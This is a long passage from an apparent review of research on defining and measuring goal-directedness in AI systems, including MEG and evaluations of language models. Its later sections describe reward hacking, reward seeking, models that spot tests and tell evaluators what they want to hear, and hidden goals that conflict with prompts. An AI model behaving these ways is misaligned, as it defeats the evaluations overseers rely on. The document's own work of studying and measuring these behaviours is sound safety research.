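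One could combine the two by changing something inside or around a system and observing whether it still heads for the same result. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, presented in 2026, proposes such interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. With a thermostat, someone could turn the dial and see the room settle at a new temperature. This would locate the setting that controls the thermostat's behaviour, but people could still disagree about whether to call that setting a goal.

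### Why goal-directedness is not optimisation

The account of agency as optimisation plus influence equates not optimising with having no goal. But a system can optimise without having a goal, as Flint's growing tree does, or have a goal without optimising.

On the behavioural view, a thermostat may have a goal, but it is not an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense because it doesn't search through possible actions.

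A system can also have a goal that it never reaches. Suppose a robot with a jammed wheel keeps turning towards its charging station and tries another route when something blocks its way, but always runs out of power before it arrives. The goal of reaching the station best explains its movements, but the robot doesn't reliably get there, so it isn't an optimising system in Flint's sense. Flint regards goal-directed agents as a subset of optimising systems, which is true only if the agents are reasonably competent.

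Whether a system actually has a goal matters for safety. A misaligned system with great influence and little competence might look dormant because it achieves nothing. If it has a goal, better knowledge or planning could make it dangerous without any change in that goal. A system with no goal would have to acquire one before it could cause harm, except by accident.

### Should the definition start from intuitions or from risk?

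One natural way to define goal-directedness is to start from a clear case, such as a system that represents a desired future, compares plans for reaching it and carries out the best one. Other systems are then goal-directed to the extent that they resemble this case in relevant ways. But which similarities are relevant depends on what the definition is for.

The 2021 review tested theories of goal-directedness against intuitions about familiar cases, much as scientists test theories against experimental data. A critic suggested starting instead from the arguments about AI risk and looking for a definition of goal-directedness that makes them work. If no such definition existed, the arguments would be wrong, which would be good news.

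One of the review's authors replied that this approach had led nowhere when he tried it. Omohundro argues that a goal-directed AI will improve itself and try to be rational because doing so would help it achieve its goals. These arguments rely on the intuitive idea that the system is trying to achieve something, which is what the definition was meant to explain. Proving that no suitable definition exists is also very hard.

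He later changed his mind because he found that the uses of the concept did narrow down its definition. If goal-directedness is to explain instrumental convergence, a system that is barely goal-directed shouldn't seek resources or resist shutdown at all. The definition should also cover systems that are competent but not perfect, because nobody is likely to build an AI that always finds the best action. And it should explain why an AI that only does what its overseer would approve of seems less goal-directed than one that maximises an outcome.

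Ngo doesn't expect goal-directedness to have a single correct definition, just as "table" and "democracy" don't. He recommends asking which traits are useful to group together, what kinds of thinking lead to power-seeking, and what kinds of training produce that thinking. Shah agrees that explanatory value captures much of what people mean by a goal, but doubts that it reveals much about risk. He would choose whichever definition makes the argument for AI risk work best.

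Whether a definition of goal-directedness starts from intuition or from arguments about risk affects which systems count. Intuitively, a mouse is goal-directed, and a definition that excluded it would seem wrong. For someone assessing catastrophic risk, the mouse matters very little, while planning over long periods matters a great deal. Starting from the risk arguments is therefore the better way to decide what developers would have to remove from a dangerous system. But a definition chosen to make an argument valid provides no evidence that any real AI fits it, so researchers still need a separate way to find out which systems do.

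## Can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

Dennett left to judgement how well the intentional stance has to work before a system counts as having a goal. Several researchers have proposed formal measures or tests instead. Because any behaviour maximises some utility function, each proposal needs a way to rule out goals invented to fit the behaviour.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of what a system does. If it is a device, it responds to its inputs by a rule, such as "turn right at a wall". If it is an agent, it chooses actions that serve a goal. An observer who starts out thinking that the two are equally likely can watch the system and apply Bayes' rule:

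P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

Here A is the probability that an agent would behave this way, averaged over the goals it might have. D is the probability that a device would do so, averaged over the rules it might follow. The averages can give more weight to simpler goals and rules, so a complicated goal invented to fit one system's behaviour adds almost nothing to A.

Orseau and colleagues first apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, plays well even without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes a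 huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

They then ran the calculation for a triangle moving around a small simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as an agent, the triangle might be heading for any of the balloons and might make mistakes. Treated as a device, its next move can depend only on its last move and what is in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion exact rules.

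| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of the minimum 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route is stronger evidence of agency than the direct one, because it is longer and no simple rule for turning explains it. The odds therefore measure the strength of the evidence for a goal, not how efficiently the triangle pursued it. The test classifies random movement as a device only because it has no option for "neither" and the device explanation fits slightly less badly.

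The result also depends on what the observer assumes about agents. In another run, the triangle headed towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation is much more probable if agents have to keep the same goal throughout, but the agent explanation is favoured by an even larger margin if they can occasionally switch goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their probability subjective.

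### Description complexity

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy defines goal-directedness using description complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A system is goal-directed if there is a goal and a set of starting beliefs with a short description, but any program that serves the goal as well as the system does, given those beliefs, is much longer. The bigger the difference in length, the more goal-directed the system is.

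For example, a short program can state the rules of chess and the goal of winning, but a program that plays like a grandmaster within normal time limits is probably much longer. The twitching robot fails the test because a program that makes it twitch is about as short as any description of a goal that would fit its behaviour.

No general method can compute description complexity, so researchers can only estimate it. Computing time is also a problem, because a short program with unlimited time could play perfect chess by checking every possible game, and the difference in length would nearly disappear. Orseau and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in their own framework. If computing time isn't counted, a device can contain a general-purpose planner, so an agent's description as a device is never much longer than its description as an agent. One remedy is to count a program's running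 time as well as its length.

### The causal test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

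Kenton and colleagues criticise *Agents and Devices* using the example of a rock. A rock is ideal for stopping water, so a test that considers only what a system actually does might mistake it for an agent. They also point out that compressing behaviour does not help when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because every possible policy already has a very short description.

Their main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time, and the mouse reaches the square it heads for 75% of the time. Trying to go right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and trying to go left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left and give the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to heading left. It will also switch if the cheese stays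 mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

The test can separate ends from means. If the experimenters give the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, it no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice. This shows that it wanted to be in a particular square only because the cheese was there.

A thermostat alone fails the test, as the reversed-wiring example showed. Most policies produced by reinforcement learning also fail, since they stop changing when training ends. But the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so Kenton and colleagues count the process as an agent. This makes the test awkward for assessing risk, because a fixed policy can still do a lot of damage after training ends.

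The test is useful for checking safety claims. One proposed content recommender would be rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that such a recommender would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on how developers build the user model. If they train it on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model's predictions, and the recommender will adapt to the new predictions. It would then influence opinions in a goal-directed way.

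The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a model of the mouse on ice leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its final goal. The proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that every agent responds perfectly to every change, and real mice and AI systems do not.

### Causal influence diagrams and MEG

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer and requires the modeller to label some variables as mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the ice. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the same mouse can be described with or without these labels, and that the test finds an agent only if the labels are there. Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), gives a number and doesn't need the labels.

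MEG uses a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable is a decision, a utility or a chance variable. Arrows into a decision show what the decision-maker knows at the time. The diagram doesn't specify the decision-maker's policy, but adding one makes it possible to calculate the probability of every outcome.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves left or right. The diagram has an arrow from the cheese's position to the mouse's move, because the mouse can see the cheese. Arrows also run from both of these variables to whether the mouse gets the cheese, and from that outcome to the mouse's utility, which is +1 with cheese and −1 without.

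MEG measures how much better we can predict the mouse's moves by supposing that it wants cheese than by guessing at random. Because that supposition doesn't specify how competent the mouse is, MEG includes a model mouse for every average utility that a mouse could achieve. Each model achieves exactly its average and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it has no built-in habits that the goal doesn't explain. Entropy is the measure of randomness, which gives MEG its name.

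For a policy π and a utility function U, the definition is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[Σ (ln p(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/n_D))].

The sum covers every decision D. Pa_D is the information available to the system when it makes that decision, and n_D is the number of options it has. p(D | Pa_D) is the probability a model assigns to the option the system chooses. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows its own policy, and the maximum selects the model that predicts best.

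For a single decision, the models all have the form

p(d | s) = e^(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ e^(β·E[U | d′, s]),

where s is what the system observes, E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of option d, and the sum covers all the options d′. The number β stands for competence. When β is 0 the model chooses at random, and as β increases it chooses the best option more reliably.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the calculation is as follows:

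1. A model mouse goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)). The best prediction matches the real mouse's 80%, which requires β = ln 2, or about 0.69.
2. The average logarithm of the model's predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
3. For random guessing, the average is ln 0.5, or about −0.69.
4. The difference is 0.19, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

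For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty. The average logarithm of its predicted probabilities is 0, so the score is one bit, or about 0.69 nats.

The model's competence should match the mouse's. If we predicted a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time with a model that goes 95% of the time, the result would be only about 0.05. The mouse would look almost aimless just because it makes mistakes.

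### Four properties of MEG

The score doesn't depend on the units of utility, because doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 and halving β gives the same predictions. If β were fixed at 1, a perfect mouse would score 0.57 under the original utilities and 0.67 under the doubled ones, even though its behaviour would be identical.

Multiplying the utilities by a negative number doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets 0.69. The best model for it has a negative β. Consistently missing the cheese is just as unlikely to be an accident as consistently finding it. A system that reliably makes people worse off could therefore get a high score for "human welfare". MacDermott and colleagues mention that a simple fix is to make the score negative if the system does worse than a random policy.

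MEG can't be below 0 because the models always include random choice, which does exactly as well as guessing. It can't be above the sum of ln n_D over all the decisions because no prediction is better than certainty. A system reaches this upper bound if it follows the only optimal policy. If two of its four options are equally good, the best model splits its prediction between them, and a system that always takes a good option scores 0.69 instead of 1.39. The upper bound rises with the number of decisions, so a perfect mouse that makes ten separate choices could score 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the policy is goal-directed rather than random, and longer tasks provide more evidence.

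Finally, a system scores zero for any utility its decisions can't affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is to choose every option equally often. This is the same as guessing, so the difference is zero.

The no-influence result connects goal-directedness to the account of agency as optimisation plus influence. As with optimisation power, a Go program may score very highly for winning but zero for anything beyond the board. A system that scores zero may still have a goal. A mouse pushing against a glass wall with cheese behind it scores zero for getting the cheese, but might run straight to it if someone removed the glass.

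MEG also has the problem of the rock in the pipe. If a modeller treats the rock's size as a decision with several options, the perfect size gets the maximum score. Observing many decisions in varied situations makes such accidental high scores less likely. But MEG compares a system only with random choice, whereas *Agents and Devices* compares it with mechanical rules. A simple reflex and a careful plan therefore get the same MEG if both always lead to the cheese.

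### Unknown goals

Researchers often don't know which goal to test for, so they can calculate MEG for a set of utility functions and take the highest score. For the mouse and the cheese, there are effectively three possibilities: the mouse wants cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

If the set of utility functions is too broad, it again includes goals invented to fit the behaviour. When utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. Allowing only utility functions over states of the world avoids the problem.

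They also prove that if a system's decisions can affect next week only by changing the state of the world tomorrow, its goal-directedness score must be at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. Testers therefore don't need to wait for a long plan to finish, as long as they measure everything about tomorrow through which the plan works. However, they can't tell from the score alone what the plan is for.

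### MEG in a simulated world

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. A program starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. The program gains 10 points on a goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square, and loses 1 on any other square. On 30% of moves, wind pushes it an extra square towards the top.

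In one experiment, the researchers made the program's choices increasingly random. Its score for the actual reward fell from 2.4 at the lowest level of randomness to almost zero at the highest. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function with the highest score, and that score fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

In the other experiment, the program always acted optimally, but the researchers made the task easier by adding goal squares.

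| Length of the goal region | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Easier tasks generally gave lower scores for the actual reward, apart from a small rise from three squares to four, because more policies do well at an easier task and so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The scores from the search stayed high because the program always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares explains its behaviour better than the actual reward does.

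In the first row, the search's best score is lower than the actual reward's score, so the search probably missed the best utility function. Its results are best read as lower bounds.

The two experiments suggest that MEG is very sensitive to mistakes. A perfect policy scored 37.8 for the one-square goal, but a little randomness cut this to 2.4. This is probably because MEG's models make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas the program in the first experiment was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. A system's score may therefore depend as much on the kind of mistakes it makes as on the number.

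These were small tests that ran on a laptop. Calculating MEG requires trying out many policies in the system's environment, which may take too much computation if the environment is complex. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different places.

In a separate article for general readers, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest that adaptation, the basis of the causal test, also comes in degrees. Researchers could measure how quickly a system adjusts to a change, how well it performs afterwards and how many kinds of change it can handle. For example, a person can adjust to cold quickly by putting on a coat, while a species may take thousands of generations to evolve thicker fur. Combining these measurements with MEG might help with MEG's dependence on the situations in which researchers observe a system.

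### A measure based on random rewards

Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a measure meant to be easier to compute, which they describe as similar to a simplified version of Kosoy's definition. It compares two ways of producing a policy. The first is to pick one at random from all possible policies. The second is to make up a random reward function and find a policy that does nearly as well as possible at it. A policy's goal-directedness is how many times more likely it is to come from the second method than the first. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate this. If the classifier is 80% confident that a policy came from the second method, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

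In random worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue to a policy's goal-directedness was how often it stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies that looked more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and reached more states, much as the power-seeking theorems predict.

Xu and Rivera also trained copies of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies got feedback on every word fragment in an answer, and others on only one or ten random fragments. The sparse feedback was meant to resemble a reward that an agent gets only occasionally and has to plan for. A classifier that examined the models' internal activity could usually tell the copies apart, even on a different set of problems. But the classifier may only have detected the training method, so the experiment doesn't show that the copies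 with sparse feedback had acquired goals.

### Is any measure objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property the system has independently of the framework.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are meant to show that MEG gives strange results. If there is no cheese in the grid, all routes are equally good for getting it, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as one searching for cheese. They conclude that, without further conditions, the definition would make any agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. But MEG scores every mouse zero in this case, as they acknowledge in a footnote. It also gives zero to a stone that can't move, and to a mouse that falls into a black hole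 whichever way it goes, provided that the model assigns the same utility to every route into the hole. In these cases, neither MEG nor an observer could distinguish a mouse that craves cheese from one that doesn't.

Their objection about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that always reaches the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from a rival. MEG gives the same score to all goals that agree on everything the testers observed. *Agents and Devices* and Kosoy's definition can favour the simplest goal, but that goal may be the wrong one. The causal test does better because testers can replace the cheese with olives and see what changes. But they can't try every variation, and a system might behave dangerously in one they left out.

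Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG's diagrams describe a single agent in a world that doesn't respond to it strategically. Suppose two mice are racing for the cheese and can watch each other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy depends on the other's, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for measuring AI systems that deal with people and with one another, although a quantity can be objective even if it is hard to calculate.

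They argue that examining a system's internal workings might not help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers could not identify from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. This is only weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who used internal activity instead of weights and tried to identify a style of training instead of a particular task.

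Defenders largely accept the critics' main claim, that the result depends on the framework. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the chosen variables. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence for goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score may mean that researchers measured the wrong variables.

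But a measurement can depend on a framework without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on the reference point, yet everyone who measures it against the ground should get the same answer. Likewise, researchers who use the same diagram, utility function and policy will calculate the same MEG. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a system has no single correct score, but the scores can still be useful. They accept that such measures may have practical value if researchers make their assumptions clear. They themselves propose observing AI systems in realistic simulations, although they concede that people may come to use these systems in ways the simulations don't anticipate.

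### What behaviour can't reveal

A mouse that walks away from cheese may dislike cheese, or it may like cheese and believe the cheese is in the other direction. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that an observer can't infer both a system's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two lead to the same actions.

Researchers can learn much more if they know the agent's goal. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that perform nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to their environment. In almost all the decision problems the theorem covers, researchers can infer an approximate causal model of the environment from such an agent's choices. Suppose an AI chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. Researchers can gradually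 increase the share of patients with the condition, note when the AI switches treatments, and infer from that point how effective the AI considers each treatment.

However, this requires testing the system under many changes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that without such tests, observers may be unable to predict what a system will do in a new situation, even if they know its goal and it has learned the effects of its actions perfectly in training.

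Their example is an AI that chooses between treatments A and B to help as many patients as possible. In training, A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%. The AI then has to treat patients who are also taking a drug that improves their blood pressure. Two internal models fit everything observers saw in training but make different predictions about these new patients.

| | Helped by A | Helped by B | The AI's choice |
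|---|---|---|---|
| In training, under either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the new drug, under one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the new drug, under the other model | 80% | 40% | A |

The disagreement is possible because only two fifths of the patients in training had good blood pressure. Among them, A worked half the time and B always worked. Nobody saw how either treatment would affect the other three fifths if a drug improved their blood pressure. With the new drug, A could therefore help between 20% and 80% of patients, and B between 40% and 100%. Since the ranges overlap, observers can't rule out either choice.

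Observers can predict more about the AI's choice if the training situation resembles the new one. Suppose 90% of the patients in training had good blood pressure, and the treatments worked for them as before. With the new drug, B would help at least 90% of patients and A at most 55%, so observers could be sure that the AI would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when observers can rule out an action in this way. If the action is dangerous, ruling it out provides a safety guarantee, provided that the AI knows the effects of its actions in training and always takes the action it considers best.

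These limits are a problem when using *Agents and Devices* or MEG to predict what a system will do in unfamiliar conditions, since both measures rely on behaviour researchers have already observed. The causal test can provide some of the missing information because it deliberately changes the conditions. For example, testers of the medical AI could include patients who already take the new drug. It is much harder to safely create the relevant conditions for a system that might seize control of a company's servers if it had the chance, and the system might recognise that it was being tested.

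## How goal-directed are today's language models?

Researchers tested formal measures such as MEG on simulated mice and small grid worlds. Language models are harder to assess because their goals can come from both the prompt and training. A user might ask a model to fix a bug, while training may have instilled other goals, such as keeping answers short or earning a high score. The model might pursue the user's goal weakly and a goal from training persistently, so researchers need separate experiments for each.

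### Lack of skill and lack of drive

A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be unable to do better, or it may not be trying very hard. MEG can't tell these apart, because mistakes of either kind lower the score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what its own skills should allow. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal" and calculate it as

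GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the best average result that a system with the model's skills could get. A model scores 1 if it used its skills fully and 0 if it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, typically off by up to about 10%. Everitt and colleagues estimate R_c in three steps:

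1. They ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors over many trials.
2. They simulate a builder that makes errors of this size for every block and then picks the two blocks that seem tallest.
3. They average the heights of the simulated towers.

Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, and two models both build towers of 16 cm. The first model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but doesn't make full use of that ability, so its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. The second measures so badly that 16 cm is the most that could be expected of it, so it scores 1.

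There were three other tasks. In one, the model knew the heights and had to decide how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the simulation sometimes replaced its actions with random ones or showed it distracting excerpts from Wikipedia. The last task combined everything, including the noisy measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, using only three to five blocks. Most models did not use their skills fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls on the two tasks that required measuring could have been due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block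 once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any.

The results also show that goal-directedness differs from performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers when they had nothing else to do. When they also had to plan the towers, they did no better than the other models, so they received lower scores for goal-directedness. The researchers found that longer conversations did not explain such drops.

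The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence, where a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Encouragement had only a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its two-block towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it did not reach the level predicted from its skills.

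Calling the shortfall a lack of drive assumes that the model understands how the steps fit together and shows its full skill on the simple subtasks. In the logs, the models nearly always seemed to have the right approach, although on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. If a model also held back on the subtasks, R_c would be too low and the model's score would be too high.

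A low score also doesn't mean that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model with a hidden goal of its own might also score low because that goal conflicts with the one in the prompt. This is a serious gap in the argument that a model is safe if it seems weakly goal-directed.

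### Looking for a goal inside a model

A model that takes a wrong turn on the way to a goal may not be pursuing the goal at that moment, or it may be mistaken about where things are. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish these two explanations by examining a model's internal activity. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it acts. The model had to cross a grid to a goal square, one move at a time, with the whole map in view.

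The model made more mistakes on harder grids. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to superficial features of particular maps.

When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. After the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Psychologists would probably call this a habit, because the behaviour continues after it has stopped serving the goal. The habit was mild, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs.

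To find out how the model represented the map, the researchers trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a model's internal activity. The probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It was poor at finding walls but good at finding the goal and the model's own position, which it placed less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted signals, identified 39% of squares on grids where the first identified 76%.

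Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the map they had decoded. On average, 58% of its mistakes would have been optimal moves if the decoded map had been correct. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

| Wall density | Optimal moves | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
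| 0 (open grid) | 100% | No mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 37.4% |

The conclusion is plausible, but the 58% figure probably overstates the evidence for it. In a fairly open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a random mistake has a fair chance of being right on a slightly different map. Mazes are a stricter test because they usually have only one correct move at each step, and in mazes the decoded map accounted for little more than a third of the mistakes.

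The probes also gave evidence of planning. Before the model started reasoning, a probe predicted its first five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model seems to start with a rough map and plan, then focus on its next step.

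These are some of the parts one would expect in a system that chooses actions by their results, but they don't amount to the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues describe. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. When the researchers altered the model's activity to move the goal or the agent, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They regard the link between these internal maps and the model's behaviour as an open question.

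### Are the mistakes steady or erratic?

In the scenarios that people fear most, a capable system makes the same kind of "mistake" again and again because it is pursuing the wrong goal. A system could also fail erratically, doing something different and pointless each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

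error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error the model's "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are entirely inconsistent.

For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests a model's code passed. Suppose the code passes a certain test in 60% of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.6, so bias² is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total error is 0.40, and the incoherence, the share due to variance, is 0.24/0.40, or 60%. If the code fails the test every time, bias² is 1, the variance is 0 and the incoherence is 0%.

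Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This pattern remained when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, even though both were about equally successful, so it was not simply a result of harder questions taking longer.

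The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. On easy questions, their remaining errors were less incoherent than those of small models. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the results were noisy.

In a smaller experiment on optimisation, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned where to head sooner than they learned to keep a steady course over many steps.

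Hägele and colleagues expect future failures on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. They reason that a language model isn't naturally an optimiser and that training it to act like one takes considerable effort. Small errors also tend to accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. Averaging several answers to a question reduced variance as expected, but a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

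The two parts of the error don't correspond neatly to wrong goals and confusion. In the programming example, the incoherence for a single test always equals the pass rate p, because p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p, so high incoherence means that another attempt might well succeed. A test the model never passes counts entirely as bias, even if the model tries a different wrong solution each time, so low incoherence may mean only that the task is too hard.

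The choice of tasks matters even more. Each task had a clearly correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training had aimed at much the same thing. If training rewards something the developers didn't want, the resulting errors would be bias, and the researchers worry that this kind of bias could dominate as models improve. Their results are good evidence that models are unreliable on long tasks, but weak evidence about whether models acquire wrong goals from badly designed rewards.

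### Reward-seeking

Training might give a model the goal of getting high scores from whatever grades its work. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes this goal, called reward seeking, from the better-known problem of reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it scores well by doing something its designers didn't intend, whereas reward seeking means working out what would score well and acting accordingly.

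Reward hacking and reward seeking can occur separately. A program that learned to spin a boat in circles during a racing game hacked its reward without any concept of a reward. A language model seeks reward without hacking it if it considers cheating on a programming task but does the work honestly because it decides that the grader would probably notice. It behaves well as long as it expects a competent grader to check its work.

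This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, since an honest model and a reward-seeker behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The method resembles the causal test for agents and works as follows:

1. Write thousands of fictional memos, news articles and papers in which the grader rewards one thing and another authority, such as users or the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite.
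2. Write a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

If R(G_f, D_¬f) is how often a copy does f when it believes that the grader wants f and the other authority doesn't, the result is

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

A positive gap means that the model's behaviour follows the grader. The researchers often convert the rates to log-odds to compare initially common behaviours with initially rare ones.

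The grader's preferences must conflict with the users' because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early trials. They also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because some models treated such statements as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of an open model that they had trained to please different authorities. The method identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, so the training may have been too weak to overcome this.

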